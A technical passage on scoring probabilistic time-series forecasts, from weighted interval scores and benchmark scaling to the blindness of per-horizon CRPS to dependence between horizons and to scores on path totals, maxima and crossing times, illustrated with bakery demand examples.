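Epidemiologists use a version called the *weighted interval score*, which combines the absolute error of the median with the interval scores of K central intervals. The median's absolute error gets weight ½, the score of an interval that should miss the outcome with probability α gets weight α/2, and the weighted sum is divided by K + ½. With these weights, the score exactly equals the average of the doubled pinball loss over the 2K + 1 quantile levels. In the five-path example with only the 80% interval, it is (½ × 3 + 0.1 × 10)/1.5 = 1.67. Its advantage is that it splits into interpretable parts,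 here 0.67 from the interval's width and 1.00 from the median's shortfall.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for forecasts of deaths at 23 quantile levels: 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, plus 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99. These levels are closer together in the tails than in the middle, so a plain average of the pinball losses gives the tails more weight than the CRPS does. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) points out that ignoring the spacing is harmless only if the levels are evenly spaced, because it then just rescales the score.

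Three forecasts show how much the levels matter. Outcomes are standard normal. One forecast is perfect. Another is too wide, with a standard deviation of 1.39, as in the previous section. The third is perfect up to its 90% quantile, but puts the remaining tenth of its probability on the value 10, which no outcome will ever come near. Their expected scores are:

| Levels averaged | Perfect | Too wide | Wild upper tail |
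|---|---|---|---|
| 9 levels, 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.617 | 0.635 | 0.617 |
| 23 levels of the Forecast Hub | 0.503 | 0.521 | 0.561 |
| 99 levels, 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.570 | 0.588 | 0.643 |
| All levels (CRPS) | 0.564 | 0.582 | 0.644 |

With nine levels, the wild forecast ties with the perfect one and beats the too-wide one. In all the other rows, the too-wide forecast beats the wild one. Scores computed from different levels are not comparable, since the same perfect forecast scores anywhere from 0.503 to 0.617. The nine-level average is too high because it leaves out the tails, where losses are small.

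Even the full CRPS gives the tails little weight. A forecast that is perfect in the middle but moves all the probability beyond its 10% and 90% quantiles onto those quantiles rules out a fifth of all outcomes. Yet its expected CRPS is 0.569, less than 1% worse than the perfect forecast's 0.564. An evaluator who cares about high extremes can use the *threshold-weighted CRPS*, which raises any path value or outcome below a chosen threshold to that threshold before scoring. With a threshold of 13, the five paths become 13, 13, 13, 13 and 18, and the score is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) uses this score for rain forecasts, because differences between degrees of "no rain" would otherwise dominate. The threshold-weighted CRPS is still proper, whereas scoring only the days with heavy rain is not, because that rewards models that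 always forecast heavy rain.

### Weighting the horizons

A path forecast has a CRPS at each horizon, and most evaluations report the unweighted average across horizons. A weighted average is also proper if the evaluator chooses the weights before seeing the outcomes.

Equal weights do not give equal influence, because errors usually grow with the horizon. In a random walk the spread at horizon h is proportional to √h, and so is the score of a perfect forecast. Over 14 days the second week then accounts for 63% of the total and the first day for under 3%. One alternative is to divide the score at each horizon by that of a simple baseline, which can change the winner:

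| | Day 1 | Day 14 | Plain average | Average ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.50 | 0.583 |
| Model B | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.45 | 0.625 |
| Baseline | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.00 | 1.000 |

Model B scores better on the plain average, and Model A scores better on the ratios. If the bakery uses the forecast only to decide tomorrow's baking, it should look at day 1 alone and choose Model A. If it uses the forecast to order flour two weeks ahead, the later days matter more. Totals also matter more, and no weighting of single-day scores can evaluate them.

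### Scaling across series in current benchmarks

Benchmarks average losses over thousands of series with different units and sizes, so they have to put the losses on a common scale. Two methods are common. *Weighted quantile loss* adds up the losses of all the series in a dataset and divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes. *Scaled quantile loss* divides each series' loss by its seasonal error, which is the average absolute difference between values one season apart in the series' history, and then averages over the series.

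Say the bakery sells about 1,000 white loaves and 10 sourdough loaves a day, with seasonal errors of 100 and 4. Model A has average losses of 40 on white and 2.4 on sourdough. Model B has losses of 44 and 1.2. The weighted loss is 0.042 for A and 0.045 for B, so A scores better, because sourdough contributes little to the total. The scaled loss is 0.50 for A and 0.37 for B, so B scores better. The weighted loss suits a bakery that cares about the total number of wasted loaves, and the scaled loss suits a comparison of forecasting ability across products.

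GIFT-Eval, a benchmark that Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) introduced with 23 datasets and about 144,000 series, uses the weighted kind. According to *t0* (2026), a paper presenting a forecasting model of that name, the evaluator adds up twice the pinball loss over all series and horizons, divides by the summed absolute outcomes, and averages over the nine levels. GIFT-Eval reports the result as CRPS, although it leaves out the outer tails. The evaluator then divides the score by that of the *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the last observed season, and takes the geometric mean over 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length. Several datasets count more than once because they appear with short, medium and long forecast lengths.

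Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use the scaled pinball loss for the 100 tasks in *fev-bench*, and they avoid repeating a dataset at several lengths. They divide each model's loss on a task by the loss of the seasonal naive baseline, take the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks, and report one minus that mean as a *skill score*, where higher is better. If a model has half the baseline's loss on one task and twice its loss on another, the geometric mean is 1, which rates the model equal to the baseline, whereas the arithmetic mean is 1.25. The geometric mean also makes the ranking of models independent of the choice of baseline, as long as no ratio is extreme enough for the benchmark to cap it.

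The choice of summary affects the ranking even when the losses stay the same. Shchur and colleagues also report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, however narrowly. Three models come out in exactly opposite orders:

| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |

TabPFN-TS wins less often but does better relative to the baseline on average over all tasks. All three are close, and a small change in the set of tasks could reorder them.

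Rankings also differ between benchmarks, as they do for three leading models that Yao and colleagues list on both fev-bench and GIFT-Eval. On fev-bench, Chronos-2 has a skill of 0.473, ahead of TiRex-2 with 0.455 and Toto-2.0 with 0.444. The order is reversed on GIFT-Eval, where lower is better and Toto-2.0 scores 0.476, TiRex-2 0.478 and Chronos-2 0.485. The scaling may be part of the reason, but the benchmarks also differ in their datasets and in their treatment of extra input variables, which many fev-bench tasks supply and Chronos-2 can use. A change of scaling doesn't always matter, since the system in *TimeRSI* (2026) came first on fev-bench under both the scaled and the weighted loss.

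Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a third benchmark, TIME, from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely used. Like GIFT-Eval, it divides each model's score by that of seasonal naive and takes a geometric mean, here over 98 tasks. For models that output a distribution, the evaluators draw 100 samples and compute quantiles from them, while other models supply their quantiles directly. For a perfect normal forecast, the sampling noise raises the nine-level score by about 1%. That is more than the 0.6% gap between the two best models on TIME in Yao and colleagues' comparison, so a model that outputs distributions could rank a place lower because of sampling noise alone.

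Qiao and colleagues found that rankings on TIME also depend on whether one averages first within each task or within each individual series, and they consider the better choice an open question. They also recommend looking at plots. On series with large, irregular swings, they saw models issue almost constant forecasts, which can still get competitive scores. Such scores may be justified, because if nobody can predict when the swings will come, the correct distribution may be nearly the same at every horizon. The best possible marginal forecast is then a flat median with wide quantiles around it.

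## Why horizon-by-horizon scores ignore dependence between horizons

A benchmark that averages the CRPS over horizons evaluates every column of the table of paths, but it never uses the rows. Forecasts with very different paths can therefore get exactly the same score. The argument has three steps:

1. A marginal score at horizon h depends only on column h and the outcome y_h. Pinball loss needs one value from the sorted column, and the CRPS needs the distances among the column's values and from each of them to the outcome. Neither calculation uses the row that a value came from.
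2. Shuffling a column moves its values to different rows, but the column still contains the same values.
3. So the score at every horizon stays the same however one shuffles the columns, and so does any average over horizons, whatever the weights.

Each way of shuffling the values within columns is a *re-pairing* of those values into paths. The second column of the five-path ensemble can be ordered in 120 ways. For the bakery's 1,000 paths over 14 days, the number of re-pairings has more than 33,000 digits, and every re-pairing gets the same marginal score.

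Here are the five paths with their original pairing, and with the second column reversed:

| | Original pairing | Reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, horizon 1 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| CRPS, horizon 2 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Average CRPS | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Pinball loss at 0.9, horizon 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pinball loss at 0.9, horizon 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two-day totals | 17, 22, 23, 28, 38 | 23, 25, 25, 27, 28 |

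The outcomes were 14 and 17, a total of 31. The original ensemble gives a one-in-five chance of a total above 30, and the reversed one gives zero chance. The mean total is 25.6 in both, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means however the values are paired.

The tie is exact at every forecast origin, so more data doesn't break it. Two ensembles drawn separately from forecasts with the same marginals will score slightly differently, but only because of sampling noise. The pairing of outcomes across horizons doesn't affect the average loss either. Suppose the bakery's forecast is 20 loaves too low on half of all Mondays and on half of all Tuesdays. The average loss is the same whether those Mondays and Tuesdays fall in the same weeks or in different ones.

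### Proper, but not strictly proper

Let P_h be the marginal distribution of forecast P at horizon h, and let Q be the true joint distribution. An average of CRPS values with positive weights w_h has the expected score

w_1 S(P_1, Q_1) + … + w_H S(P_H, Q_H).

Each term is smallest when P_h = Q_h, so no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and the average is a proper score for the joint distribution. A forecast has the same expected score as the true distribution exactly when all its marginals are correct. Many joint forecasts meet this condition, so the average is not strictly proper for the joint distribution, even though the CRPS is strictly proper at each horizon. In the example with two standard normal horizons and a correlation of 0.8, the correct forecast and the independent one both have an expected CRPS of 0.564 at each horizon.

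*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) derives this kind of result from two general principles. A proper score stays proper when the same transformation is first applied to the forecast and the outcome, and a weighted sum of proper scores is proper if the weights are nonnegative. In a marginal score, the transformation keeps horizon h and drops the rest of the path. A strictly proper score stays strictly proper if the transformation is injective, which means that different paths always give different results. This one isn't injective, since (8, 9) and (8, 20) both become 8. Injectivity is sufficient but not necessary, so its absence doesn't prove that marginal scores aren't strictly proper, but the tie between the two forecasts above does.

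A weighted sum of strictly proper marginal scores is strictly proper only for the marginal distributions. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, call such a sum strictly proper for the whole vector of horizons, but add that it can't identify the correlation structure. They therefore combine it with a separate score for the copula.

Wrong dependence can still affect a marginal score indirectly, because in step-by-step simulation an error in the link between two days usually distorts the marginal distribution on the second day. Suppose a model simulates the normal example with (z_1, 0.5 z_1 + 0.6 z_2) instead of (z_1, 0.8 z_1 + 0.6 z_2). Its standard deviation at horizon 2 is then 0.78 instead of 1, which raises the CRPS. But the independent, comonotone and Gaussian-copula completions of the same quantiles all get the same marginal score, apart from sampling noise.

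### What marginals leave open

Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove a related result about the forecasts themselves. For any continuous marginals over two or more horizons, there are joint distributions with those marginals that give different probabilities to events that depend on the path. Their proof uses the two extreme copulas for a pair of horizons. The comonotone copula keeps both horizons at the same quantile level, and the countermonotone copula puts them at opposite levels, so the 90% quantile at one horizon comes with the 10% quantile at the other.

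If two horizons are jointly normal and each has a standard normal marginal, the chance that their total exceeds 3 is 6.7% under perfect positive correlation and zero under perfect negative correlation, because the two values then always cancel. Each correlation in between gives a different probability, such as 1.7% for independent horizons and 5.7% for a correlation of 0.8. Infinitely many joint distributions therefore have the same marginals but give different probabilities for the total.

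How much this matters depends on the question. Perez-Diaz and colleagues list six forecasting tasks:

| Task | Example | Are marginals enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval at each horizon | Furnace temperature minute by minute | Yes |
| Band that contains the whole path | Computing load over the next 24 hours | Only for a cautious band |
| Probability of an event over the whole period | Weekly loss on a portfolio | No |
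| First crossing of a threshold, or time spent beyond it | Machine vibration, air pollution | No |
| Total over a window | Demand in a holiday week | Only for the expected total |
| Scenarios for stress tests | Passenger load on a metro | No |

The cautious band splits the permitted error across the horizons. For the band to contain the whole 24-hour path with at least 95% probability, each hourly interval may miss with probability 0.05/24, about 0.2%. If the marginals are right, the chance of at least one miss is then at most 5%, however the hours depend on each other. If neighbouring hours move together, the band is wider than it needs to be.

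Perez-Diaz and colleagues give inconsistent advice on window totals. In their guidance on choosing metrics, they recommend the CRPS or pinball loss and say that marginals are sufficient. But in describing the task, they point out that a quantile of a sum is not the sum of the quantiles, and that finding the full distribution of a total requires knowing the dependence between horizons. Their recommendation therefore holds only for users who need just the expected total.

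### When marginal scores are enough

Yao and colleagues, whose own model generates whole paths, nevertheless see good reasons for the popularity of marginal scores. These scores summarise quality step by step in a way that is easy to interpret, and they support common decisions in inventory planning, resource allocation and risk management. Whether this is true of a particular decision depends on how its cost is built up. Suppose the user chooses an action a_h for each horizon in advance, and the total cost is a sum of terms c_h(a_h, y_h), each of which involves the outcome at one horizon only. Then

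E[c_1(a_1, Y_1) + … + c_H(a_H, Y_H)] = E[c_1(a_1, Y_1)] + … + E[c_H(a_H, Y_H)],

and each term on the right depends only on the marginal distribution at its own horizon. Dependence has no effect on the expected cost, so it can't affect the best action either.

The bakery's fresh bread fits this description, because unsold loaves go in the bin each evening. Suppose demand each day is normal with mean 200 and standard deviation 20, and the correlation between days k apart is 0.8^k. With the costs given earlier for missing and unsold loaves, the bakery should bake the 90% quantile, 226 loaves. Its expected cost is then about €14 a day, or €197 a fortnight. A forecast that wrongly treats the days as independent leads to the same 226 loaves and the same expected cost. Marginals would be enough even if the bakery had to choose one daily quantity for all 14 days, because the total cost would still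 be a sum of daily costs.

This can fail when a cost depends on several outcomes together, as when unsold stock carries over to the next day. It can also fail when more than the average cost matters. Correlated days produce more very good and very bad fortnights, so a bakery that could go bankrupt after one bad fortnight needs to know the distribution of its total cost.

So marginal forecasts suffice for inventory planning if the goods spoil overnight, and for risk management if the risk concerns a single day. The blog post *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* gives the examples of a hotel deciding whether to buy more beach chairs for today's guests, and a grid operator asking whether wind power will cover the next hour's load. It also lists electricity load forecasting in general, which is right for a power station that can meet each hour's load separately, but not for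 a grid that relies on stored energy.

### Decisions that span several horizons

The same bakery orders flour once a fortnight and wants a 90% chance that it will last until the next order. A forecast that treats days as independent puts the 90% quantile of total demand at 2,896 loaves, but the true correlations between days raise it to 3,040. A bakery that orders flour for 2,896 loaves runs out in 30% of fortnights instead of 10%, even though its forecast distribution for each day is correct.

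Many businesses ignore this dependence when they set safety stock with the formula Zσ√L, where σ is the standard deviation of weekly forecast errors, L is the lead time in weeks and Z depends on the desired service level. The square root is correct only if errors in different weeks are uncorrelated and have the same variance. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026) examines a consumer goods company that used this formula. Of 153 products, 50.3% had strong positive correlation between successive weekly errors, and only 0.7% had strong negative correlation. The average correlation in the positive group was 0.35. If the correlation fades geometrically as the weeks get further apart, the total error over four weeks has a standard deviation 29% larger than the formula assumes.

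Fernández-Palacios and colleagues instead measured the errors summed over the whole period an order has to cover. In a simulation of one year, their method reduced average inventory by 9.9% with no statistically significant loss in the share of demand served. But the method also corrected for biased forecasts and other problems, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of dependence.

With sample paths, the blog post's procedure for timing an order is simple. A company has 900 units in stock, deliveries take two months, and it accepts a 10% risk of running out. It computes the running total of demand along each path, finds the first month in which the 90% quantile of these totals exceeds 900, and orders two months earlier. (The post says that the chance of running out exceeds 90% at that point, but it has only just passed 10%.)

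A pumped-storage plant that balances a grid absorbs the difference between actual and forecast load, so its reservoir needs enough headroom for the accumulated difference. Suppose hourly forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 MW and a correlation of 0.8^k between hours k apart. To cover the sum of a day's errors on 95% of days, the plant needs 26 MWh of headroom. Treating the errors as independent gives 9.6 MWh, which the sum would exceed on 47% of days.

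Real errors behave similarly. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) compared 95% bands for the daily sum of errors with and without the dependence between hours. In two tests, the sum fell outside the band that assumed independence on 47.6% and 55.6% of days, and outside the band that included dependence on 6.1% and 5.2%. The paper also proves that assuming independence makes the headroom too small exactly when the covariances between different hours have a positive sum. If errors tend to cancel out, assuming independence gives the plant more headroom than it needs.

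The importance of dependence between horizons also varies with the length of the period a decision covers. *Sizing Co-located Storage for Uncertain Renewable Energy Sold Through Forward Contracts* (2022) cites a study of microgrids in which models with poorly matched autocorrelation understated the storage needed by as much as 50%. But it considers daily autocorrelation less important for storage that lasts up to six hours than for storage that lasts a day or more.

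Perez-Diaz and colleagues use the example of a risk manager who wants the probability of losing more than 5% over five trading days. Suppose daily returns are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1%, and the fund must reduce its position if that probability exceeds 2%. If the days are independent, the probability is 1.3% and the fund can keep its position. If every pair of days has a correlation of 0.1, it is 2.9% and the fund has to sell, even though the forecast for each day is the same.

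Suppose an engineer services a machine early if there is more than a 10% chance that its vibration will exceed a safety limit in the next ten days. The forecast gives a 2% chance for each day. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance is about 18%, and the engineer services the machine now. If vibration is so persistent that a machine over the limit on one day is over it on all ten, the chance is 2%, and the engineer can wait.

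The independence assumption overstates the risk here, whereas it understated the risk for flour and storage. Assuming independence also understates how long an exceedance lasts. If air pollution has a 20% chance of exceeding the legal limit on each of four days, the chance of exceeding it on all four is 0.16% under independence and 20% under perfect dependence. For the machine, the marginals alone imply that the chance of at least one exceedance is between 2% and 20%, but the engineer's threshold of 10% falls inside that range.

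## Pinball loss applied to totals, maxima and crossing times

Marginal scores can't evaluate a forecast of the fortnight's total, but pinball loss and the CRPS can when applied to the total itself, because it is a single number. The evaluator sums each path to get m simulated totals, then scores them against the actual total in the same way as a column of the table. The same procedure works for any path functional, as long as the evaluator computes the functional within each row before taking quantiles.

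Here are three functionals of the five-path ensemble. The last is the first day on which demand exceeds 13, set to 3 for paths where it never does.

| | Outcome | Original pairing | Reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 31 | 17, 22, 23, 28, 38 | 23, 25, 25, 27, 28 |
| Maximum | 17 | 9, 12, 12, 15, 20 | 12, 13, 15, 18, 20 |
| First day above 13 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 |

At level 0.9, the quantile of the total is 38 under the original pairing, and the loss is 0.1 × (38 − 31) = 0.7. Under the reversed pairing, the quantile is 28 and the loss is 0.9 × (31 − 28) = 2.7. The two ensembles have the same marginal scores, so the difference in loss comes from the pairing.

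But a single outcome doesn't show which pairing is better. At level 0.5, the pinball loss for the total is 4.0 with the original pairing and 3.0 with the reversed one, while the CRPS of the total is almost the same for both (4.36 and 4.44). The reversed pairing also has the lower CRPS for the maximum (1.32 against 2.60) and for the crossing time (0.80 against 1.00). As with any score, comparing the pairings requires averaging over many forecast origins.

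### What wrong dependence costs

In the normal example, expected losses average out this luck. The total of the two horizons has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, so its standard deviation is 1.90 and its 0.9 quantile is 2.43. The forecast that treats the horizons as independent gives the total a standard deviation of 1.41 and a 0.9 quantile of 1.81. The actual total exceeds that forecast quantile 17% of the time instead of 10%.

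| Score of the total | Correct forecast | Independent forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss, level 0.5 | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0% |
| Pinball loss, level 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.353 | 6% |
| Pinball loss, level 0.99 | 0.051 | 0.065 | 28% |
| CRPS | 1.070 | 1.090 | 2% |

The median of the total is zero under both forecasts, so their losses at level 0.5 are equal. The error is in the spread and matters most in the tails. The CRPS averages over all levels and increases by only 2%. An evaluator who cares about bad fortnights therefore learns more from the loss at a high level, although estimating a 0.99 quantile takes many more paths.

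### The quantile of a total is not the total of the quantiles

The quantiles at each horizon generally do not add up to the quantile of the total. In the normal example, the two 0.9 quantiles add up to 2.56, but the 0.9 quantile of the total is 2.43. For the bakery, fourteen daily 90% quantiles of 226 loaves add up to about 3,160, but the 90% quantile of fortnightly demand is 3,040. A bakery that orders flour for 3,160 loaves runs out in about 3% of fortnights instead of the intended 10%, and pays to store the extra flour.

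The τ-quantile of the total equals the sum of the τ-quantiles at every level τ only if a single probability level U determines the whole path, so that the value at each horizon h is Q_h(U), where Q_h is the quantile function at that horizon. The total is then Q_1(U) + … + Q_H(U). This sum never falls as U rises, so its τ-quantile is its value at U = τ, which is the sum of the τ-quantiles. Otherwise, the two can still agree at a single level, as they do at the median of the normal example.

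Adding daily quantiles can underestimate the quantile of the total. Suppose that each day, independently, there is a 6% chance of a wedding order for 100 loaves. The 90% quantile of each day's wedding orders is zero, so the daily quantiles add up to zero. Over two days the chance of at least one order is 11.6%, so the 90% quantile of the total is 100 loaves.

Some quantile models get round the problem by treating the total over each period of interest as an additional target. *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* quotes a 2018 paper by Madeka and colleagues, which points out that such a model learns overlapping periods separately, so its forecasts can contradict each other. For example, it might put the 90% quantile of two-week demand below that of the first week alone, which is impossible if demand can't be negative. Totals of sample paths can't contradict each other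 in this way, because they are all calculated from the same paths.

### Maxima and crossing times

Assuming independence when values are positively correlated sets the high quantile of their total too low and that of their maximum too high. In the normal example, the 0.9 quantile of the larger of the two values is 1.49 under the correct forecast and 1.63 under independence. The quantile is higher under independence because two independent values give two separate chances of a high one, while correlated values tend to be high together. The same forecast can therefore overestimate an oven's peak load and underestimate the flour needed.

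A crossing time needs a rule for paths that never cross the threshold. Yao and colleagues set it to H + 1, one step after the last horizon. All later crossings then get the same value, so the score can't distinguish a forecast that a machine will fail the day after the forecast period from a forecast that it will last another year.

Assigning H + 1 to paths that never cross also affects how the score weights its parts. For a whole-number quantity like a crossing day, the CRPS is a sum of Brier scores, one for each event "the path has crossed by day k", with k from 1 to H. With H + 20 in place of H + 1, the event "the path has crossed by day H" would count twenty times instead of once. Both versions are proper, but the second mainly evaluates the forecast of whether a crossing happens at all and gives little weight to the day.

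The engineer's machine has a 2% chance of exceeding the limit each day. If the days are independent, the share of paths that have crossed passes 10% on day 6, so the 0.1 quantile of the crossing time is 6. Under perfect persistence, only 2% of paths ever cross, so the 0.1 quantile is 11, the code for no crossing.

### Quantile loss on spans of demand

Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) made scoring totals prominent in machine learning with *DeepAR*, a model for retail demand. They trained a single recurrent neural network on the sales histories of many products and simulated sample paths step by step. They defined a *span* by its lead time L and its length S. For each product, they summed each path over the S steps that start L steps after the forecast origin, took a quantile of these sums, and computed its pinball loss against actual total demand over the span. They then divided the summed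 losses of all products by the summed demand.

The formula in their appendix swaps the two weights, so at level 0.9 it penalises overshooting nine times as heavily as undershooting. It also doubles the loss, which is harmless. For the totals of the five-path ensemble, it gives 12.6 for the original pairing and 0.6 for the reversed one, whereas the correct doubled losses are 1.4 and 5.4. The swap is presumably a misprint, but anyone who copies the formula will favour forecasts of the 10% quantile when scoring the 90% quantile.

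Their results for 39,700 products sold by Amazon show how much the ranking can depend on the span. The table gives losses at level 0.9 relative to an earlier state space model, so values below 1 are better than that model:

| Model | Single weeks, averaged over 33 | Total, weeks 1–2 | Total, weeks 1–8 | Total, weeks 4–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.38 | 1.45 |
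| Similar network with normal distributions | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.74 | 2.09 |

The network with normal distributions beats the state space model by a third on single weeks but has twice its loss on the twelve-week total. Dependence between weeks and bias are both possible reasons. Bias matters more for totals because random errors partly cancel while a constant error adds up. If a forecast is 5 units too low every week and independent weekly errors have a standard deviation of 20, the bias is 0.25 standard deviations for one week and 0.87 for the twelve-week total. The table's columns also cover different weeks, so the table doesn't isolate either cause.

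In a separate test, Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus isolated the effect of dependence by shuffling DeepAR's simulated values within each week, which leaves the marginals unchanged. The shuffling made no difference for a single week, but for a nine-week total it worsened the forecasts' calibration and raised the loss at level 0.9 by 10%.

### Why these scores are proper, and what they miss

The transformation principle of Pic and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, covers all of these scores, and its proof is short. Let g be a functional, g(P) the distribution of g(Y) when the path Y comes from P, and S a proper score for single numbers. The new score is

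S_g(P, y) = S(g(P), g(y)).

If outcomes come from Q, then g(Y) comes from g(Q). Since S is proper, no forecast distribution for g(Y) has a lower expected score than g(Q), which is what a forecast of the true joint distribution Q gives. This holds for any g, such as a total, a maximum, the variance of the values along a path, the fraction of days above a threshold, or the difference between the values at two horizons raised to a power, which the variogram score uses.

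The evaluator still has to apply a proper score to the result. Pic and colleagues discuss a weather forecasting method that compares the structure, amplitude and location of rain areas. Its ensemble version is improper because it puts the forecast mean into error functions that the mean doesn't minimise, so the true distribution doesn't get the best expected score.

Each score identifies only the distribution of its own functional. Suppose a forecast for the normal example treats the horizons as independent but gives each a variance of 1.8. The total then has the correct variance, 3.6, so the forecast scores the same as the true distribution on every score of the total, even though its marginals and its dependence are both wrong. Adding the CRPS at each horizon detects the error, because it rises from 0.564 for the true distribution to 0.578 for this forecast.

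Correct marginals and a correct total determine the correlation between two normal horizons, but not the correlations among three. Suppose every horizon has variance 1. One forecast has a correlation of 0.6 between the first two horizons and none elsewhere, and another has a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. Both give a total with variance 4.2, but the total of the first two horizons has variance 3.2 under the first forecast and 2.4 under the second. Fourteen days have 91 pairs, and the variance of the fortnightly total depends on them only through the sum of their covariances. Determining a joint distribution completely requires the distribution of every weighted sum of the horizons.

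Pic and colleagues recommend simple scores despite this, because a better score for the total means a better forecast of the total, while it can be hard to tell why a forecast scores better on the entire path. They suggest using several simple scores, each aimed at one feature, and a weighted sum if the evaluator needs a single number. The choice of weights matters because the scores have different scales. For a perfect forecast of the bakery's demand, the expected CRPS is about 11 loaves for a single day and 106 for the fortnight's total. With equal weights the total accounts for 90% of the sum, so an evaluator may prefer to divide each score by a baseline's score before adding them.

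A functional useful for evaluation may not be useful for training. Yao and colleagues added the CRPS of each path's mean and maximum to their model's training loss. Their overall measure of path quality, which includes totals and maxima, then fell slightly from 0.5252 to 0.5221 (higher is better).

### Adding across series: CRPS-Sum

Forecasts of many series at once raise a similar question about dependence between series. *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes* (Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues, 2019) introduced *CRPS-Sum* for this purpose. At each time step, the evaluator adds up all the series within each path, computes the CRPS of these sums against the sum of the outcomes, and averages the scores over the horizons.

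CRPS-Sum adds across series, whereas DeepAR's loss adds across time. Because CRPS-Sum scores each horizon separately, it can't detect wrong dependence between horizons, and for a single series it is the average CRPS. If a bakery forecasts white and sourdough loaves together, CRPS-Sum evaluates the total number of loaves on Monday and on Tuesday, but not the total for both days combined.

CRPS-Sum can distinguish models that have similar ordinary CRPS. Across six datasets with 8 to 2,000 series each, a neural network with a copula averaged 1.1 times the CRPS of the paper's own model, GP-Copula, but 1.7 times its CRPS-Sum. Later papers adopted the score, and *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors (2024)* still uses it to assess dependence between series.

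Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022), in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, tested whether CRPS-Sum deserves this role. They first simulated pairs of normal series with various correlations and found that the score hardly responds to a wrong correlation if the true one is positive, but responds strongly if it is negative. The formulas for the normal example show the same asymmetry. If the true correlation is 0.8, wrongly assuming independence makes the forecast standard deviation of the sum a quarter too small and raises the expected CRPS by 2%. If the true correlation is −0.8, the same assumption makes the standard deviation more than twice its true value and raises the expected CRPS by 23%. The asymmetry is therefore a property of sums, and it is a defect only if the user wants to know about the correlation itself.

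Cancellation is a more serious problem. If one series is always the negative of the other, their sum is always zero, so a forecast of zero for both gets a perfect CRPS-Sum no matter how much each series varies.

Koochali and colleagues then compared GP-Copula with two deliberately naive forecasts of the daily exchange rates of eight currencies. One forecast used the average of the eight latest rates for every currency, and the other used each currency's own latest rate. Both added a tiny amount of random noise.

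| Forecast | CRPS | CRPS-Sum |
|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0092 | 0.0070 |
| Same average for all currencies | 0.4425 | 0.0049 |
| Each currency's latest rate | 0.0077 | 0.0048 |

The same-average forecast has a CRPS 48 times that of GP-Copula but a better CRPS-Sum. Its eight copies of the average add up to the total of the latest rates, so the large errors for individual currencies cancel exactly in the sum.

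The latest-rate forecast beats GP-Copula on both scores and on the energy score. Koochali and colleagues found this surprising because the latest-rate forecast's paths look like random noise. But exchange rates behave much like random walks, for which the latest value is very hard to beat, and the test covered only five periods of 30 days. The scores may therefore rank GP-Copula correctly here, and the case against CRPS-Sum rests on the same-average forecast. Koochali and colleagues advise avoiding CRPS-Sum if possible, and otherwise checking the CRPS of each series first. They criticise several papers that report only CRPS-Sum, which would not have exposed the same-average forecast as a poor one.

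### Choosing the functional

The decision that the forecast supports usually determines the functional. These are some examples, several of them from the tasks that Perez-Diaz and colleagues list:

| Decision | Number to compute from each path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How much flour to order for a fortnight | Total over 14 days | Pinball loss at the level set by the costs |
| How large a storage reservoir to build | Highest point of the running total | Pinball loss at a high level |
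| When to service a machine | First day above the vibration limit | CRPS |
| Whether to issue a heat warning for three hot days in a row | Lowest of the three daily mean temperatures | Brier score at the warning threshold |
| How to plan for persistent air pollution | Number of days above the legal limit | CRPS |

The right functional depends on the decision. A reservoir can overflow at noon even if the day's errors cancel out by midnight, so the total for the day is the wrong functional. If an order placed today arrives in five months and has to last for three, the relevant total covers only months 6 to 8. In the blog post's example, the 90% quantile of that total is 554 units.

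If the user can write down the cost of each action under each outcome, that cost can be the score. The evaluator finds the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast's paths, then records that action's cost under the actual outcome. This score is proper because no forecast can lead to an action with a lower expected cost under the true distribution than the best action for that distribution. The pinball loss on the flour order is a special case.

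Many forecasts serve several users or none in particular, which gives the evaluator a wide choice of scores. A 14-day forecast has 105 different spans of consecutive days, so three quantile levels give 315 possible scores. On the Amazon data, DeepAR's loss at level 0.9 was 43% lower than the state space model's for single weeks and 3% higher for the total of weeks 4 to 15, so someone who looked at the results first could have chosen one that favored either model. (The DeepAR paper reports both.) If an evaluator compares two equally good models on 20 unrelated functionals, with a 5% significance test for each, the chance that at least one test finds a difference is 64%. Overlapping spans have related scores, which lowers this chance but doesn't remove the problem. The evaluator can avoid it by fixing the functionals, levels and weights before seeing any results, or by choosing them on one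 set of forecast origins and testing on another.

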